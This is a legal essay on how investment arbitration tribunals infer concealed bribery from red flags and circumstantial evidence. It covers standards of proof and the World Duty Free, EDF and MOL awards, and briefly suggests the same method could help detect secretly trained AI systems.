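# Inferring concealed corruption from red flags in investment arbitration, and whether the method could expose hidden AI training

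## Why hidden bribery has to be inferred, and what a red flag is

In investment arbitration, a foreign investor brings a claim against a state before a panel of arbitrators, usually under an investment treaty. A mining company that has lost its licence, or a builder whose contract a new government has cancelled, can use it to seek compensation without going through that state's courts. The outcome of some disputes depends on whether there was bribery. The state alleges that the investor paid a bribe to get the licence, or the investor alleges that an official demanded one. Bribery is hardly ever documented, so the arbitrators have to infer whether it happened from surrounding facts, such as a large fee to a consultant who did no visible work. Lawyers call such facts red flags. Anyone policing an international limit on artificial intelligence (AI) would face a similar difficulty, because a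 state or company that secretly trained a forbidden system would also take care to leave no record of it.

### How an investment claim works

Most claims start from a bilateral investment treaty, in which each state promises to treat the other's investors fairly and to compensate them if it takes their property. The treaty usually contains a standing offer to arbitrate, which an investor accepts by filing a claim. *International investment agreements database update* (2026), from the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, reports 3,369 investment agreements, and UNCTAD's *Update on investor–State arbitrations* (2026) lists 1,463 known treaty cases up to the end of 2025. The true number is probably higher, since some arbitrations stay fully confidential.

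The World Bank's International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID) administers many investment arbitrations. It had registered 1,118 cases by June 2026, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *ICSID caseload statistics 2026 key trends and insights* (2026), and 62% of the cases from the latest year rested on bilateral treaties. *Chapter IV* of ICSID's founding convention sets out the arbitration procedure. The investor sends a request to the Secretary-General, who registers it unless it is plainly outside the Centre's jurisdiction. Unless the parties agree otherwise, each side appoints one arbitrator and the two sides together choose a third, who presides. The tribunal rules on its own jurisdiction, meaning its power to hear the case, either first or along with the rest of the dispute. It decides by majority and must give its reasons in a written decision called the award.

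The losing party cannot appeal an ICSID award, but it can ask a new committee of three to annul it on five grounds: an improperly constituted tribunal, a manifest excess of powers, corruption of an arbitrator, a serious breach of a fundamental rule of procedure, or a failure to give reasons. An ordinary mistake about whether a bribe took place is not one of these grounds. A party can also seek revision if it discovers a decisive fact that neither it nor the tribunal knew, but only within three years of the award, so a bribe discovered after that comes too late. Courts in every member state must enforce the money part of the award as if it were a final judgment of their own, though the rules that protect state property from seizure still apply.

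National courts have more power to review awards from arbitrations outside ICSID. A court at the legal seat of the arbitration can set the award aside, and a court elsewhere can refuse to enforce it. Both can do so on grounds that include public policy, so judges may have to consider the bribery question again.

### How bribery enters a case, and what a finding costs

Most anti-corruption treaties define bribery in much the same way. *The Arbitral Tribunal's Duty and Power to Address Corruption Sua Sponte* (Baizeau and Hayes, 2017) takes the United Nations convention as its main reference point. The convention covers promising, offering or giving a public official an undue advantage, directly or through someone else, so that the official will act or refrain from acting in the course of official duties. A promise counts even if no money has been paid.

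States usually raise bribery as a defence. Many treaties contain a legality requirement, which limits protection to investments made in accordance with the host state's law, and nearly every state's law forbids bribery. The standard example of a claim that failed on this ground is *Metal-Tech v. Uzbekistan* (2013). Metal-Tech was an Israeli company with a stake in a metals plant in Uzbekistan, and the treaty covered assets "implemented in accordance with the laws and regulations" of the host state. The ICSID tribunal applied those words to how the investment began, not to how the company later ran it. It found that there had been corruption at the start and declined jurisdiction. Metal-Tech had asked for about $174 million, according to IISD's *Metal-Tech v. Uzbekistan* (2018), and it lost the whole claim without a ruling on whether Uzbekistan had mistreated it.

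A treaty with no such clause gives an investor limited protection. Some tribunals read a legality requirement into every investment treaty. Others treat a claim arising from bribery as inadmissible, or rely on transnational public policy, the basic norms shared by most states that tribunals will not help a party to breach. Baizeau and Hayes observe that the choice of legal ground makes little difference to the outcome, since a finding of corruption typically ends in dismissal. They also note that few tribunals had made such a finding.

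Sometimes the investor alleges that an official demanded a bribe and that the state punished it for refusing. If true, this breaches the treaty promise of fair and equitable treatment. But an investor who paid the bribe will generally lose any claim, even if the official asked for it, and the state can still use the bribery as a defence even though its own official took the money. Critics point out that this gives governments a reason to tolerate bribery and raise it only if an investor sues.

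### Why the proof is usually indirect

Both parties to a bribe can go to prison for it, so both want it kept secret. They either put nothing in writing or disguise the deal, typically as a consultancy contract. The people who could describe it would incriminate themselves. Even professional checks can miss it. Baizeau and Hayes give the example of Unaoil, a Monaco company that a well-known law firm, major accounting firms and a specialist anti-bribery organisation had all declared clean. In 2016, press reports said leaked emails showed Unaoil had bribed officials around the world on behalf of multinational clients.

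Arbitrators lack the search warrants and summonses that a prosecutor would use to uncover hidden bribery. Under the ICSID Convention, a tribunal may call on the parties to produce documents and may visit the scene of the dispute, but it has no power over anyone else. It cannot make a bank disclose who owns an account, compel a consultant to testify, or order a search. The state has its own police and prosecutors, so tribunals have sometimes counted it against a state that it alleged bribery in the arbitration but prosecuted nobody at home.

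That leaves inference from circumstantial evidence, which lawyers distinguish from direct evidence. Suppose that a mining company paid a consultant $2 million in the month when a minister signed its licence, and the state now alleges a bribe. If the consultant testifies that he carried half the money to the minister's house, his testimony is direct evidence, because a tribunal that believes him has nothing left to infer. Circumstantial evidence is evidence of surrounding facts from which the tribunal must infer the disputed fact. In this case, the surrounding facts might be that the consultant is the minister's cousin, has never worked in mining and wrote no report. The ICSID tribunal in *Metal-Tech* remarked that corruption is inherently hard to establish and that circumstantial evidence can therefore prove it.

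The party with the burden of proof must prove a fact or lose on that point. In this example the state alleges the bribe, so it loses on the point if the tribunal finds the evidence evenly balanced. Some lawyers would shift the burden once the signs of bribery are strong enough, and require the company to show that its payments were honest. They argue that an honest company can easily produce the consultant's work, while the state may never be able to produce evidence of the bribe. Their opponents reply that due process forbids making a party disprove an accusation, and that many other things are hard to prove too.

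The standard of proof is how convinced a tribunal must be before it treats a fact as proved. Under the balance of probabilities, the ordinary civil standard, the fact need only be more likely than not, so a tribunal that thought the mining company's bribe 60% likely would find it proved. That tribunal would probably reject the allegation if it required clear and convincing evidence, which is a higher standard but still below the criminal one. Tribunals have disagreed for years about which of the two standards to apply to bribery.

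An adverse inference is a conclusion that a tribunal draws against a party for failing to produce evidence it should have produced. Say the tribunal orders the mining company to hand over the consultant's reports, and the company produces nothing and gives no good reason. The tribunal may conclude that the reports would have damaged the company's case, or that the consultant never wrote any. The International Bar Association's rules on evidence, which the *Metal-Tech* tribunal used as guidance, expressly allow a tribunal to conclude that a missing document would have hurt the party withholding it. Adverse inferences partly make up for the tribunal's lack of power to search, because withholding evidence can hurt a party's case. Tribunals have to use them with some care, since companies do lose files and people sometimes keep quiet for innocent reasons.

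### From a warning before the deal to evidence after it

Red flags come from American criminal law. Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in 1977, after the Watergate investigation led to revelations that many US companies were bribing officials abroad. A high proportion of such bribes go through an agent or other intermediary, so the Act prohibited paying anyone when the payer had "reason to know" that the money would end up with a foreign official. *Red Flags or Other Indicators of Corruption in International Arbitration* (2024), a study by the International Chamber of Commerce, recounts how critics objected that a company could commit this crime through mere carelessness, and how Congress required knowledge instead in 1988. But the Act defines knowledge broadly. The US Department of Justice explains in its guide that a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists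 counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe the opposite, so executives cannot protect themselves by deliberately avoiding the truth.

The phrase "red flag" does not appear in the Act. Enforcement authorities introduced it soon afterwards to describe signs that should make a company look more closely at an agent before paying. A company that ignored them risked a finding that it had known about the bribery. *United States v. Kozeny* shows how such signs can be used at trial as evidence of what a defendant knew. In 2009, a jury convicted a businessman of conspiring to bribe officials in Azerbaijan in a scheme to encourage the privatisation of the state oil company. According to the US Department of Justice's summary of the evidence, he knew that corruption was pervasive there, knew his business partner's reputation, had set up two companies to shield himself and other investors from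 liability, and had wondered aloud on a conference call whether the partner was bribing people.

Official and professional lists of red flags have since multiplied. None is exhaustive, but the same entries recur, and ICC sorts them into general flags, which belong to the setting, and specific flags, which belong to the particular people and deal:

- Country (general): the country, or the government in office, has a reputation for corruption.
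- Industry (general): the business depends on large public contracts or licences, as in defence, construction, oil and mining.
- Payment (specific): the fee is far above the value of the work, or goes in cash, to an offshore account, or to someone other than the person named in the contract.
- Consultant (specific): the consultant lacks relevant experience, is close to an official, came on that official's recommendation, or works through a shell company with hidden owners.
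- Timing (specific): the consultant appears just before or after the state awards a contract, or earns a large fee on the day of the award.

Specific flags usually carry more weight. In a case involving the telecoms company Alcatel, investigators noticed that its agents in Costa Rica were perfume salesmen with no telecommunications experience, which is hard to explain innocently. A country's poor reputation, by contrast, attaches to every investor there, including the honest ones, and the best-known rankings measure how corrupt people think a country is. Green flags are facts that point away from misconduct, such as real checks on a consultant before hiring or an audit of the consultant's work.

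Parties in arbitration now cite these same lists for a different purpose. A compliance officer uses them before a deal to judge whether the risk is tolerable, while a tribunal uses them years later to decide whether a particular bribe happened. Mistakes also have different consequences. If the officer is too suspicious, the company loses an honest consultant and finds another, so a sensible screening list includes anything that might signal trouble, even offshore companies and success fees, which many legitimate businesses use. A sign on such a list can justify a closer look but still be poor proof of bribery, and if a tribunal is too suspicious, an honest investor can lose a claim the size of Metal-Tech's.

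ICC therefore holds that a red flag has no probative force of its own. It proposes a three-step method in which the tribunal identifies the flags, checks each one, and only then weighs them all together with any contrary evidence. On this view, flags are only the input to a process that may yield circumstantial evidence. A flag must also bear on something the accuser is legally required to prove. If the accusation is that a consultancy contract was itself a vehicle for bribes, the tribunal has to determine the contract's purpose, and a lack of any real services is highly relevant. If the accusation is that a bribe secured a mining licence, there must also be a causal link between the bribe and the licence, and evidence about the consultant's fee may do little to establish that link.

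Hindsight can also mislead a tribunal. A consultant's conviction in 2015 does not show what the investor could have known when it hired him in 2005. Standards of care have changed too. For almost 20 years the American statute was the only one against bribing foreign officials, and other capital-exporting countries began to pass similar laws only after an international convention of 1997. If an investor from one of those countries hired an agent in 1994 without a background check, it may have been doing what most of its competitors did, and a tribunal that counts the missing check as a red flag is applying a later standard.

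## World Duty Free v. Kenya (2006): bribery proved by the investor's own account

World Duty Free v. Kenya, a landmark award on bribery in investment arbitration, is a poor guide to proving corruption by inference, because the investor's own chief executive told the tribunal about the payment. The arbitrators had to decide whether the payment was a bribe and, if so, whether the company could still sue. Lawyers nonetheless often cite the award when they discuss proof by inference.

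### The airport contract and the briefcase

Nasir Ibrahim Ali managed House of Perfume, a distributor in Dubai. In 1988 he decided to open duty-free shops in Africa, starting with Kenya, and asked Rashid Sajjad, a well-connected Kenyan businessman, how to get the licences. The ICSID award, *World Duty Free Company Limited v. Republic of Kenya* (2006), quotes Ali's account of what happened next. Sajjad offered to arrange meetings, the first with President Daniel arap Moi. Sajjad said that protocol required a "personal donation" to the president, and that $2 million in cash would be appropriate.

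Ali sent the money to Sajjad's bank in London in February 1989. The next month Sajjad drove him to Moi's residence with a briefcase that held $500,000 in Kenyan shillings. Sajjad left it by the wall while Ali presented his plan, which the president approved. On the way back Ali looked inside and found that someone had replaced the money with fresh corn.

On 27 April 1989 Kenya signed a contract with House of Perfume to build, maintain and run duty-free complexes at Nairobi and Mombasa airports. The lease was for ten years, renewable for another ten, at $1 million a year. The contract did not mention the payment to Moi. In 1990 the parties replaced House of Perfume with World Duty Free, an Isle of Man company that Ali also managed and later owned with his wife.

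The later dispute was unrelated to the donation. Ali said that in 1992 Moi's associates had used World Duty Free's name in the Goldenberg fraud to pay for the president's re-election campaign. The fraud collected export subsidies on gold and diamonds that did not exist. Ali accused the government of then seizing the company to destroy the evidence. A Kenyan court had put it into receivership in 1998 at the request of Kamlesh Pattni, the man Ali blamed for the fraud, and Kenya deported Ali the following year. Kenya replied that this was a private quarrel between Ali and Pattni over who owned the company, and that it had deported Ali because of a criminal conviction in Dubai. World Duty Free began its ICSID arbitration in June 2000. It asked for the return of the shops and its lost profits, or else about $500 million.

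The company did not mention the payment for two and a half years. In December 2002 it filed Ali's statement with its full case, probably because it wanted Kenya to refund the bribe, which it had listed among its recoverable costs as an "investment facilitation fee". Three months later, Kenya applied to have the claim dismissed.

### An admitted payment

Kenya did not deny that Ali had paid, so the tribunal treated the payment as established. The parties disagreed only about whether it was a bribe. World Duty Free said it was a gift of protocol, or a contribution to *harambee*, the Kenyan custom of pooling money for community projects. Ali testified in 2006 that he had never thought he was bribing anyone.

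The tribunal accepted that visitors bring gifts to heads of state and that *harambee* is a long-established practice, although a Kenyan task force had reported in 2003 that officials were abusing it for extortion. But Ali's own evidence ruled out a donation for public purposes. He said he had gone to Sajjad for licences and understood the money to be payment for doing business with the government. He felt uncomfortable because it looked to him like a bribe, and he treated it as part of the price of the contract. The tribunal had "no doubt" that the payments to Moi and Sajjad were bribes to obtain the 1989 agreement.

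The cash, the secrecy and the intermediary close to the president would appear on any list of red flags. But nobody needed them to prove that money had changed hands, and the man who made the payment gave the tribunal direct evidence of its purpose. Kenya had also invoked a presumption in English law that such a payment is meant to influence its recipient and does so. The tribunal did not rely on that presumption either, and remarked that the case did not depend on presumptions or on different standards of proof. It would have made the same finding on the balance of probabilities or on clear and convincing evidence, so the award does not help a later tribunal choose between those standards.

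In *Nailing Corruption*, the arbitrator Sophie Nappert similarly calls the case unusual because the corruption was squarely in evidence. She argues that the investor's admission of the bribe sets it apart from other cases in which states have used bribery or fraud as a complete defence.

If Ali had kept quiet, Kenya would have had very little evidence. The tribunal found that the state did not know of the payment until the company disclosed it more than 13 years later. Moi did not testify, and the tribunal rejected World Duty Free's request to summon him and Sajjad. At best, Kenya's lawyers might have found the letter of credit through which Ali paid Sajjad and pointed out that the contract followed about two months later. Kenya would then have had to rely on red flags, and it might have lost. Argentina did lose in a similar situation. Brewster (2024), in *Arbitrating Corruption*, describes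 how Siemens won more than $217 million from it over a cancelled identity-card contract before the company's corrupt payments came to light. Siemens later pleaded guilty to violating the American anti-bribery statute and did not try to enforce the award.

### Why the bribe defeated the claim

World Duty Free brought its claim under its contract with Kenya, which included an ICSID arbitration clause. IISD's *World Duty Free v. Kenya* (2011) points out that no investment treaty applied, which may limit the award's relevance to treaty cases. Because there was no treaty clause on legality to apply, the tribunal relied on transnational public policy and the law governing the contract.

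When a national court refuses to enforce a foreign award on public policy grounds, it applies its own state's norms. Lawyers often call these norms "international public policy", although they vary from one state to another. Transnational public policy is supposed to be the same everywhere, which creates a risk that arbitrators will present their own moral views as universal law. The tribunal therefore said that it had to check treaties, national laws and earlier decisions to establish whether a transnational norm existed.

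The tribunal found that most countries, if not all, criminalize bribery, and that Kenya had done so since 1956. It listed anti-corruption conventions from the Americas, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the African Union and the United Nations. It also relied on arbitral decisions going back to 1963, when Judge Gunnar Lagergren declined to hear a dispute over commissions in Argentina because a very substantial part of the money must have been meant for bribes.

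World Duty Free objected that the international consensus against bribery had emerged after 1989. All the conventions on the tribunal's list date from 1996 or later. The tribunal conceded that a convention binds only the states that join it, and only from the time they join, but held that by concluding these conventions states had confirmed a condemnation of bribery already expressed in their own laws. This is a good answer on the facts, because paying a president for a contract was already a felony in Kenya in 1989. Showing that everyone in Kenya paid bribes would not have helped World Duty Free either, because earlier tribunals had always rejected that excuse.

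The tribunal concluded that it could not uphold claims based on "contracts of corruption" or on contracts obtained by corruption. The agreement in Lagergren's case was a contract of corruption because it was itself a channel for bribes. The airport contract was obtained by corruption, but running duty-free shops is a lawful business, and Ali said he had spent about $27 million on the airports. The rule can therefore remove legal protection from a large and useful investment because the contract behind it was obtained with a bribe.

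The contract named English law in one article and Kenyan law in another, but this made no practical difference because Kenya had adopted the English common law of contract by statute. The claim failed under that law for two separate reasons.

The tribunal relied partly on the old rule that a court will not help a claimant whose case rests on the claimant's own illegal act. To avoid this rule, World Duty Free described the payment as an earlier, separate deal to secure an audience with Moi. The tribunal answered that every bribe is secret, so if secrecy made a bribe a separate transaction, every corrupt contract would survive. World Duty Free also argued that it was innocent because it did not yet exist when Ali paid. The tribunal rejected this because Ali had been the driving force behind both companies.

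The other reason was that English law lets a party cancel a contract if the other side bribed its agent. Such a contract is voidable, meaning that it remains valid unless the wronged party cancels it. Kenya cancelled in April 2003. World Duty Free argued that this was too late, because Kenya had performed the contract for years and President Moi had known about the payment. The tribunal replied that a party cannot waive a right without knowing of it, and that Moi's knowledge did not count as the state's because he had acted corruptly and to Kenya's detriment.

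Neither side had suggested that the arbitration clause itself had been obtained by bribery, so the clause remained valid and the tribunal, unlike the one in *Metal-Tech*, accepted jurisdiction. It then dismissed the claims without deciding whether Kenya had seized the company, so the result for the investor was much the same as in *Metal-Tech*.

### How a complicit state benefits

Kenya escaped a claim of about $500 million because its own president had taken a bribe. World Duty Free asked the tribunal to weigh the two sides' misconduct against each other, citing English judges and the Law Commission, an official law reform body, who favored a more flexible rule. The tribunal had "some sympathy" with their view, but the strict rule was still settled English law in 2006. The arbitrators would not have helped Ali even if they had been free to weigh the fault, because he had not yet put any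 money into Kenya when Sajjad told him how much to pay and could have decided not to invest. On that reasoning, a tribunal might decide differently if an official demanded money from an investor who had already built shops and could not move them.

The tribunal called it "highly disturbing" that Kenya's complete defence was the crime of its own former president, who had apparently asked for the bribe and whom Kenya had apparently neither prosecuted nor sued. But it answered that the rule against enforcing contracts obtained by bribery exists to protect the public, not the parties, and the public here included the taxpayers of one of the world's poorest countries. The tribunal quoted Lord Mansfield, an English judge who explained in 1775 that a defendant benefits from this rule only by accident. Kenya would also have lost if it had paid a bribe and then sued on the contract.

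The arbitrators did not treat Kenya as the winner when they allocated costs. Each side paid its own lawyers and half the costs of the arbitration, and the *Metal-Tech* tribunal later split costs in a similar way. According to Wolters Kluwer's *How Far Do Tribunals Have a Duty to Investigate Corruption?*, the tribunal in Spentex v. Uzbekistan (2016) went further. It urged Uzbekistan to donate to a United Nations anti-corruption initiative, and would otherwise have ordered it to pay costs.

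Brewster reports that many scholars think this is not enough, because the investor still bears the whole penalty and the state keeps its incentive to tolerate bribery. If Ali was right, for example, the president's circle took his money and later his company, and the payment prevented any ruling on the loss of the company. *International Investment Arbitration and Corruption Claims* (Odumosu 2012) concludes from the case that investment tribunals are not equipped to deal fully with corruption, partly because this tribunal could not examine Kenya's political climate.

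Brewster nevertheless defends the rule. Companies pursue profit, so the threat of losing a claim gives them a reason to monitor staff and dismiss those who bribe. Governments depend on political support, and their leaders lose little of it over an arbitral award made years later, so making states pay would probably not lead to reform. Citizens, already harmed by the corruption, would also have to compensate the investor who took part in it. This is a strong argument against paying people like Ali, but the rule leaves the officials who took the money unpunished. Brewster accepts that arbitrators are badly placed to punish them and looks to other institutions to do so.

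### A second award and the Kenyan High Court

In 2008 World Duty Free started another arbitration, against the Kenya Airports Authority, over contracts that rested on the same 1989 agreement. Nation's *Kamlesh Pattni loses Sh9.4bn case on airport duty free shops* reports that the company was by then associated with Pattni, Ali's old opponent. The company claimed that the authority had evicted it from its premises. In December 2012 the sole arbitrator, the retired judge Edward Torgbor, awarded it $49,096,557 plus 12% interest.

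The authority had withdrawn from the proceedings, and neither side had raised the bribe. Torgbor considered the 2006 findings outside his jurisdiction and said that a tribunal does not normally "roam around" looking for issues that the parties have not raised. The Kenyan High Court disagreed. In October 2018, it set the award aside as contrary to public policy because the underlying agreement came from corruption. The court noted that at least three bundles of documents before Torgbor had contained the ICSID award. It said that a tribunal should "pause and interrogate" any allegation of corruption that comes to its attention, even if neither party has pleaded it. Business Daily's *Pattni takes battle for Sh8.5bn to Appeal Court* reports that the company then filed a notice of appeal.

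Kenyan law also lets a court set aside an award that decides matters outside the dispute the parties submitted. After this ruling, an arbitrator therefore risks having an award set aside either for ignoring a bribe or for ruling on one that nobody mentioned. The sensible course is probably to ask the parties about the suspected bribe and invite evidence. That was easy enough here, because a published award rested on the payer's own testimony. It is harder for an arbitrator who has noticed only an oversized consultancy fee, so Wolters Kluwer expects the decision to have limited influence beyond its unusual facts.

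## EDF v. Romania (2009) and the dispute over heightened proof

EDF v. Romania was another dispute about airport duty-free shops, but this investor said it had refused to pay a bribe. EDF (Services) Limited, a British company unrelated to the French electricity group, owned shares in two joint ventures with Romanian state firms. The ventures sold duty-free and other goods at several airports and on aircraft, and EDF claimed $132.5 million after losing the business, according to UNCTAD's *EDF v. Romania*. It argued, among other things, that officials had wanted a bribe to let it continue. With no payment to trace, the tribunal had to judge people's accounts of private conversations from years earlier.

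### The request and the recording

EDF said members of the Romanian government had asked its chairman, Henrique Weil, for $2.5 million in 2001. It named two officials, one of them Liana Iacob, who worked for Prime Minister Adrian Nastase, and said the request came on the prime minister's behalf. The evidence came from EDF's own side, including testimony from Weil and from Marco Katz, a manager at one of the joint ventures. Katz had visited Iacob at her Bucharest home on the evening of 19 October 2001 and emailed Weil about it straight afterwards. Iacob gave the tribunal a different account of the meeting.

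In April 2008, twelve days before the hearing, EDF offered the tribunal a recording of that conversation. The company said a journalist working on an article for the Financial Times had supplied it that day. The arbitrators postponed the hearing, took four rounds of submissions, and refused to admit the recording. They gave their reasons in ICSID's *Procedural Order N° 3* (2008).

EDF had only a digital copy of the recording. Romania immediately asked for the original tape but never received it. Romania's expert found 20 breaks in the copy and signs of possible digital editing, while EDF's expert attributed the breaks to a voice-activated recorder and found no evidence of editing. The tribunal did not choose between the experts, because only the original could have settled the point. Both sides accepted that the beginning and end were missing, and the copy ran for less than 27 minutes, although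 Katz had reported a meeting of about 90 minutes. The tribunal considered the lack of authentication enough to exclude the recording.

The tribunal added that the recording had been made secretly in Iacob's home, in breach of Romanian law, and that admitting it would offend good faith. This part of the decision is harder to defend, because a recording is about the best evidence a person can get of an official asking them for a bribe, and officials who ask for bribes do not consent to being recorded. But the tribunal also said that whether illegally obtained evidence is admissible depends on the circumstances.

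The tribunal also objected to how late EDF had produced the recording. EDF insisted that neither it nor Katz had known about the recording before the journalist got in touch. But its own expert said the microphone had been on the male speaker's chest, and Katz had confirmed that the male voice was his. EDF suggested, without offering any evidence, that an intelligence service might have been spying on Iacob. The tribunal concluded that Katz had worn the recorder, that Weil had known about the tape since 2001, and that EDF had treated Romania unfairly by holding it back.

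Nobody had admitted making the tape, so the arbitrators inferred this conclusion from the position of the microphone, Katz's close relationship with Weil, his email and the lack of a plausible alternative. In effect, they found that a company had misled them, which is a serious charge, without requiring clear and convincing evidence. The evidence may well have met that standard, but the arbitrators expressly required it a year later when they ruled on the bribe.

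### Why the claim of solicitation failed

In the ICSID case *EDF (Services) Limited v. Romania* (2009), the tribunal accepted that a request for a bribe would breach the treaty. It also acknowledged, in paragraph 221, that corruption is notoriously difficult to prove. But EDF was accusing people at the highest level of the Romanian government, and the tribunal held that such a serious accusation required clear and convincing evidence. It found that EDF's evidence fell far short of that standard.

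Without the recording, EDF had little evidence beyond the testimony of Weil and Katz, and the arbitrators had already disbelieved Katz about the tape. Romania's anti-corruption prosecutors had investigated and closed the matter, and EDF had asked them to reopen it the day after it produced the recording. The tribunal also required proof that the officials were asking for bribes on the government's behalf and not for themselves. This is hard for an investor to prove without access to what officials say to each other.

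The tribunal dismissed all of EDF's claims. *ICSID Tribunal Confirms that Allegations of Corruption Must Be Substantiated* (Whitsitt, 2009) treated the decision as confirming a strict rule, and parties accused of bribery have cited paragraph 221 ever since. But EDF would probably have lost under the ordinary standard too. If the evidence was far from clear and convincing, and consisted mainly of contested testimony from interested witnesses, it probably did not show that the alleged bribe request was more likely than not to have happened.

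### Was there a consensus?

In paragraph 221, the tribunal also asserted a "general consensus" among tribunals and commentators in favour of a high standard of proof. This claim had some support. Four months earlier, the tribunal in *Siag v. Egypt* had said in paragraph 326 that most legal systems commonly hold serious allegations such as fraud to a high standard, and an essay in *Liber Amicorum Eric Bergsten* cites the two awards together.

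Other surveys contradict it. Khvalei concluded in *Standards of Proof for Allegations of Corruption in International Arbitration* that most tribunals had started from the ordinary standard. Khvalei also lists "more likely than not" among the higher standards, although that phrase usually defines the ordinary one, which suggests that lawyers use these terms loosely. The tribunal in the Permanent Court of Arbitration case *MOL v Croatia* (2016) reviewed the competing approaches and found no consensus on how to reconcile them (para. 118). Jus Mundi's *Standard of proof* (2023) likewise reports no uniform practice on corruption and fraud.

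One reason is that the rules do not specify a standard of proof. Duggal (2019), in *Principles of evidence in investor-state arbitration*, quotes a committee that reviewed an award against Argentina. The committee observed that the ICSID Convention and Arbitration Rules contain no provision on the standard, and concluded that a tribunal need not state one. Duggal objects that this is unfair, since a party may prepare its evidence for a lower standard than the tribunal applies. Leaving the standard unstated also makes the awards difficult to count, because a tribunal can reject an allegation without saying how convinced it would have needed to be.

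### Grave charges and improbable ones

The usual argument for a heightened standard of proof is that bribery is a serious crime and most people do not commit serious crimes, so a tribunal should need more convincing than it would about a late delivery. This argument does not separate how convinced the tribunal must be from how much evidence it takes to convince it.

Suppose one investor says a customs clerk at a notoriously corrupt port asked for a $500 bribe, and another says a supreme court judge in a country with very little corruption asked for $5 million. A tribunal could apply the balance of probabilities to both claims and still want much more evidence against the judge, because it considers that claim less likely from the start. If it started at 40% for the clerk and 5% for the judge, the evidence would have to raise each figure above the same 50% threshold. A tribunal that also raised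 the threshold to 75% for the judge because the claim was unlikely would be counting the improbability twice.

The ICSID tribunal in *Libananco v. Turkey* (2011) made this distinction in paragraph 125. It agreed that a graver charge requires more confidence in the evidence, but said that this does not necessarily mean a higher standard. An inherently improbable fact may simply need more persuasive evidence. Turkey had cited a decision in which the House of Lords, then the highest British court, said that judges may have to examine some facts more critically than others, but that the civil standard does not vary.

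*Rompetrol v. Romania* (2013) took a similar position. A Dutch company complained about Romanian criminal investigations, and Romania argued that allegations of bad faith against a state require clear and convincing evidence. The tribunal said that an adjudicator might be reluctant to accept some grave allegations on circumstantial inferences alone. It then adopted the balance of probabilities as the general standard in paragraph 183, with a "more nuanced approach" to seriously wrongful conduct by officials.

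Neither *Libananco* nor *Rompetrol* is a strong precedent on bribery. *Libananco* concerned alleged fraud, and the tribunal said in paragraph 126 that the point was "of academic interest only", because the case depended on whether the investor had owned certain shares in time. The *Rompetrol* tribunal expressly distinguished the irregular conduct before it from corruption. But their reasoning answers the argument that more serious allegations need more proof, because a serious allegation is not always improbable. The accused official's rank is also a poor guide to how probable an allegation is. The *EDF* tribunal wanted more proof because the accusation reached the top of the government, yet in *World Duty Free* the president took the money.

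A more sophisticated argument for heightened proof relies on the legal presumption that people act in good faith. The tribunal in *MOL* asked how a tribunal could find bad faith on evidence that made it merely more likely than not, without disregarding the presumption. But the presumption is only a starting point. If the evidence persuades the tribunal that bribery is more likely than not, it has overcome the presumption.

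### What else could justify a higher standard

Concern for reputation does not depend on how probable corruption is. The officials whom EDF accused could testify, but because they were not parties to the case, they could not challenge the other evidence or seek annulment of the award. A published finding that they had asked for bribes might have ended their careers. The risk to reputation is a good reason to be careful, but it applies to both sides. An investor that really was asked for a bribe, and loses because the standard is too high, also ends up looking dishonest.

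The legal consequences are another reason for heightened proof, but this reason is much stronger when a state accuses an investor than it was in EDF, where the investor accused Romania. If a state proves bribery as a defence, the investor can lose its whole claim, as Metal-Tech did, whereas a state whose official is proved to have solicited a bribe has to pay compensation, the normal result of any treaty breach proved on the ordinary standard.

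Some lawyers add that bribery is easy to allege, since a government facing a $130 million claim risks little by accusing the investor, as does an investor by accusing a minister. But the accuser already has the burden of proof, and a bare accusation fails under any standard. Tribunals can also order a party that brings a baseless charge to pay the other side's costs. Raising the standard would mostly affect accusers who have substantial evidence, not those who make careless allegations.

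Opponents of a heightened standard usually begin by arguing that it rewards whoever best hides or destroys the evidence of a bribe. But honest companies have no records of bribes either, so if tribunals accepted weaker proof because proof is scarce, they would condemn more of the innocent along with the guilty. Secrecy is a better argument for using circumstantial evidence properly than for accepting weaker proof. An approach proposed by the lawyer Constantine Partasides, whom the tribunal in *MOL* quoted, helps an accuser without changing the threshold. He would keep the balance of probabilities and have arbitrators fill gaps with reasonable inferences, more readily when someone has deliberately concealed the facts.

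Opponents of heightened proof also argue that the criminal standard would be out of place because arbitration is civil and nobody goes to prison, however severe the financial and reputational damage. This argument does not decide between the balance of probabilities and clear and convincing evidence, because both are civil standards. Kantor (2022) notes in *The Burden of Persuasion and Weight of Proof for Claims of Corruption* that many common law jurisdictions require clear and convincing evidence of fraud in ordinary civil cases.

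A better objection to the heightened standard may be that it is unpredictable. The tribunal in *MOL* observed that some arbitrators will not feel "convinced" of a grave charge until they have no reasonable doubt left. Those arbitrators would in effect be applying the criminal standard. The tribunal also called it "fatuous" to define the heightened standard as 67% certainty or any other number. That may be right, but without a number, two arbitrators who agree on "clear and convincing" may require quite different levels of confidence, and the parties cannot know which level they have to meet.

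On balance, the arguments favour the ordinary standard of proof, at least when an investor alleges solicitation of a bribe. The case for a higher standard is stronger when a finding of corruption would defeat the investor's whole claim, and it depends on how harmful a wrong finding would be compared with a missed bribe.

### Croatia v. MOL: failure on the ordinary standard

The *MOL* award is a useful test because much of the evidence had already been through a criminal trial. IISD's *UNCITRAL tribunal dismisses allegations of Hungarian investor's bribery* (2017) traces the dispute to the privatisation of INA, Croatia's state-owned energy company, in which the Hungarian oil company MOL invested. In 2009 Croatia and MOL signed agreements that gave MOL much greater control of INA. Croatia later asked a tribunal to declare the agreements void, alleging that MOL had promised Prime Minister Ivo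 Sanader €10 million and had paid half of it through intermediaries.

Unlike in *EDF*, the state was the claimant, the dispute was about contracts, and Croatian courts spoke of "a high degree of probability". In paragraph 125 the Permanent Court of Arbitration tribunal said that it need not resolve the theoretical difficulties if the allegations failed even on the balance of probabilities. It then adopted the test that Croatia itself had proposed, whether the evidence produced "reasonable certainty", a phrase from *Metal-Tech*. The tribunal was not very precise about how strict this test was. It suggested that being persuaded may require more than finding something more likely than not, but also reasoned that evidence which failed the test would necessarily fail any heightened one.

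The finding is in paragraph 330. Croatia relied mainly on Robert Ježić, a businessman who said he had been the intermediary. The tribunal listed 13 implausibilities in his story. For example, he said Sanader had discussed the bribe in government offices with secretaries nearby, although the two men sometimes drove around town alone. Sanader had also let one of the agreements go ahead before any money moved. Ježić had sworn to hand over the money to a Croatian court within 30 days but still had it, and nobody had charged him with a crime. The tribunal called him "a witness unworthy of belief" with a strong motive to shift the blame onto Sanader.

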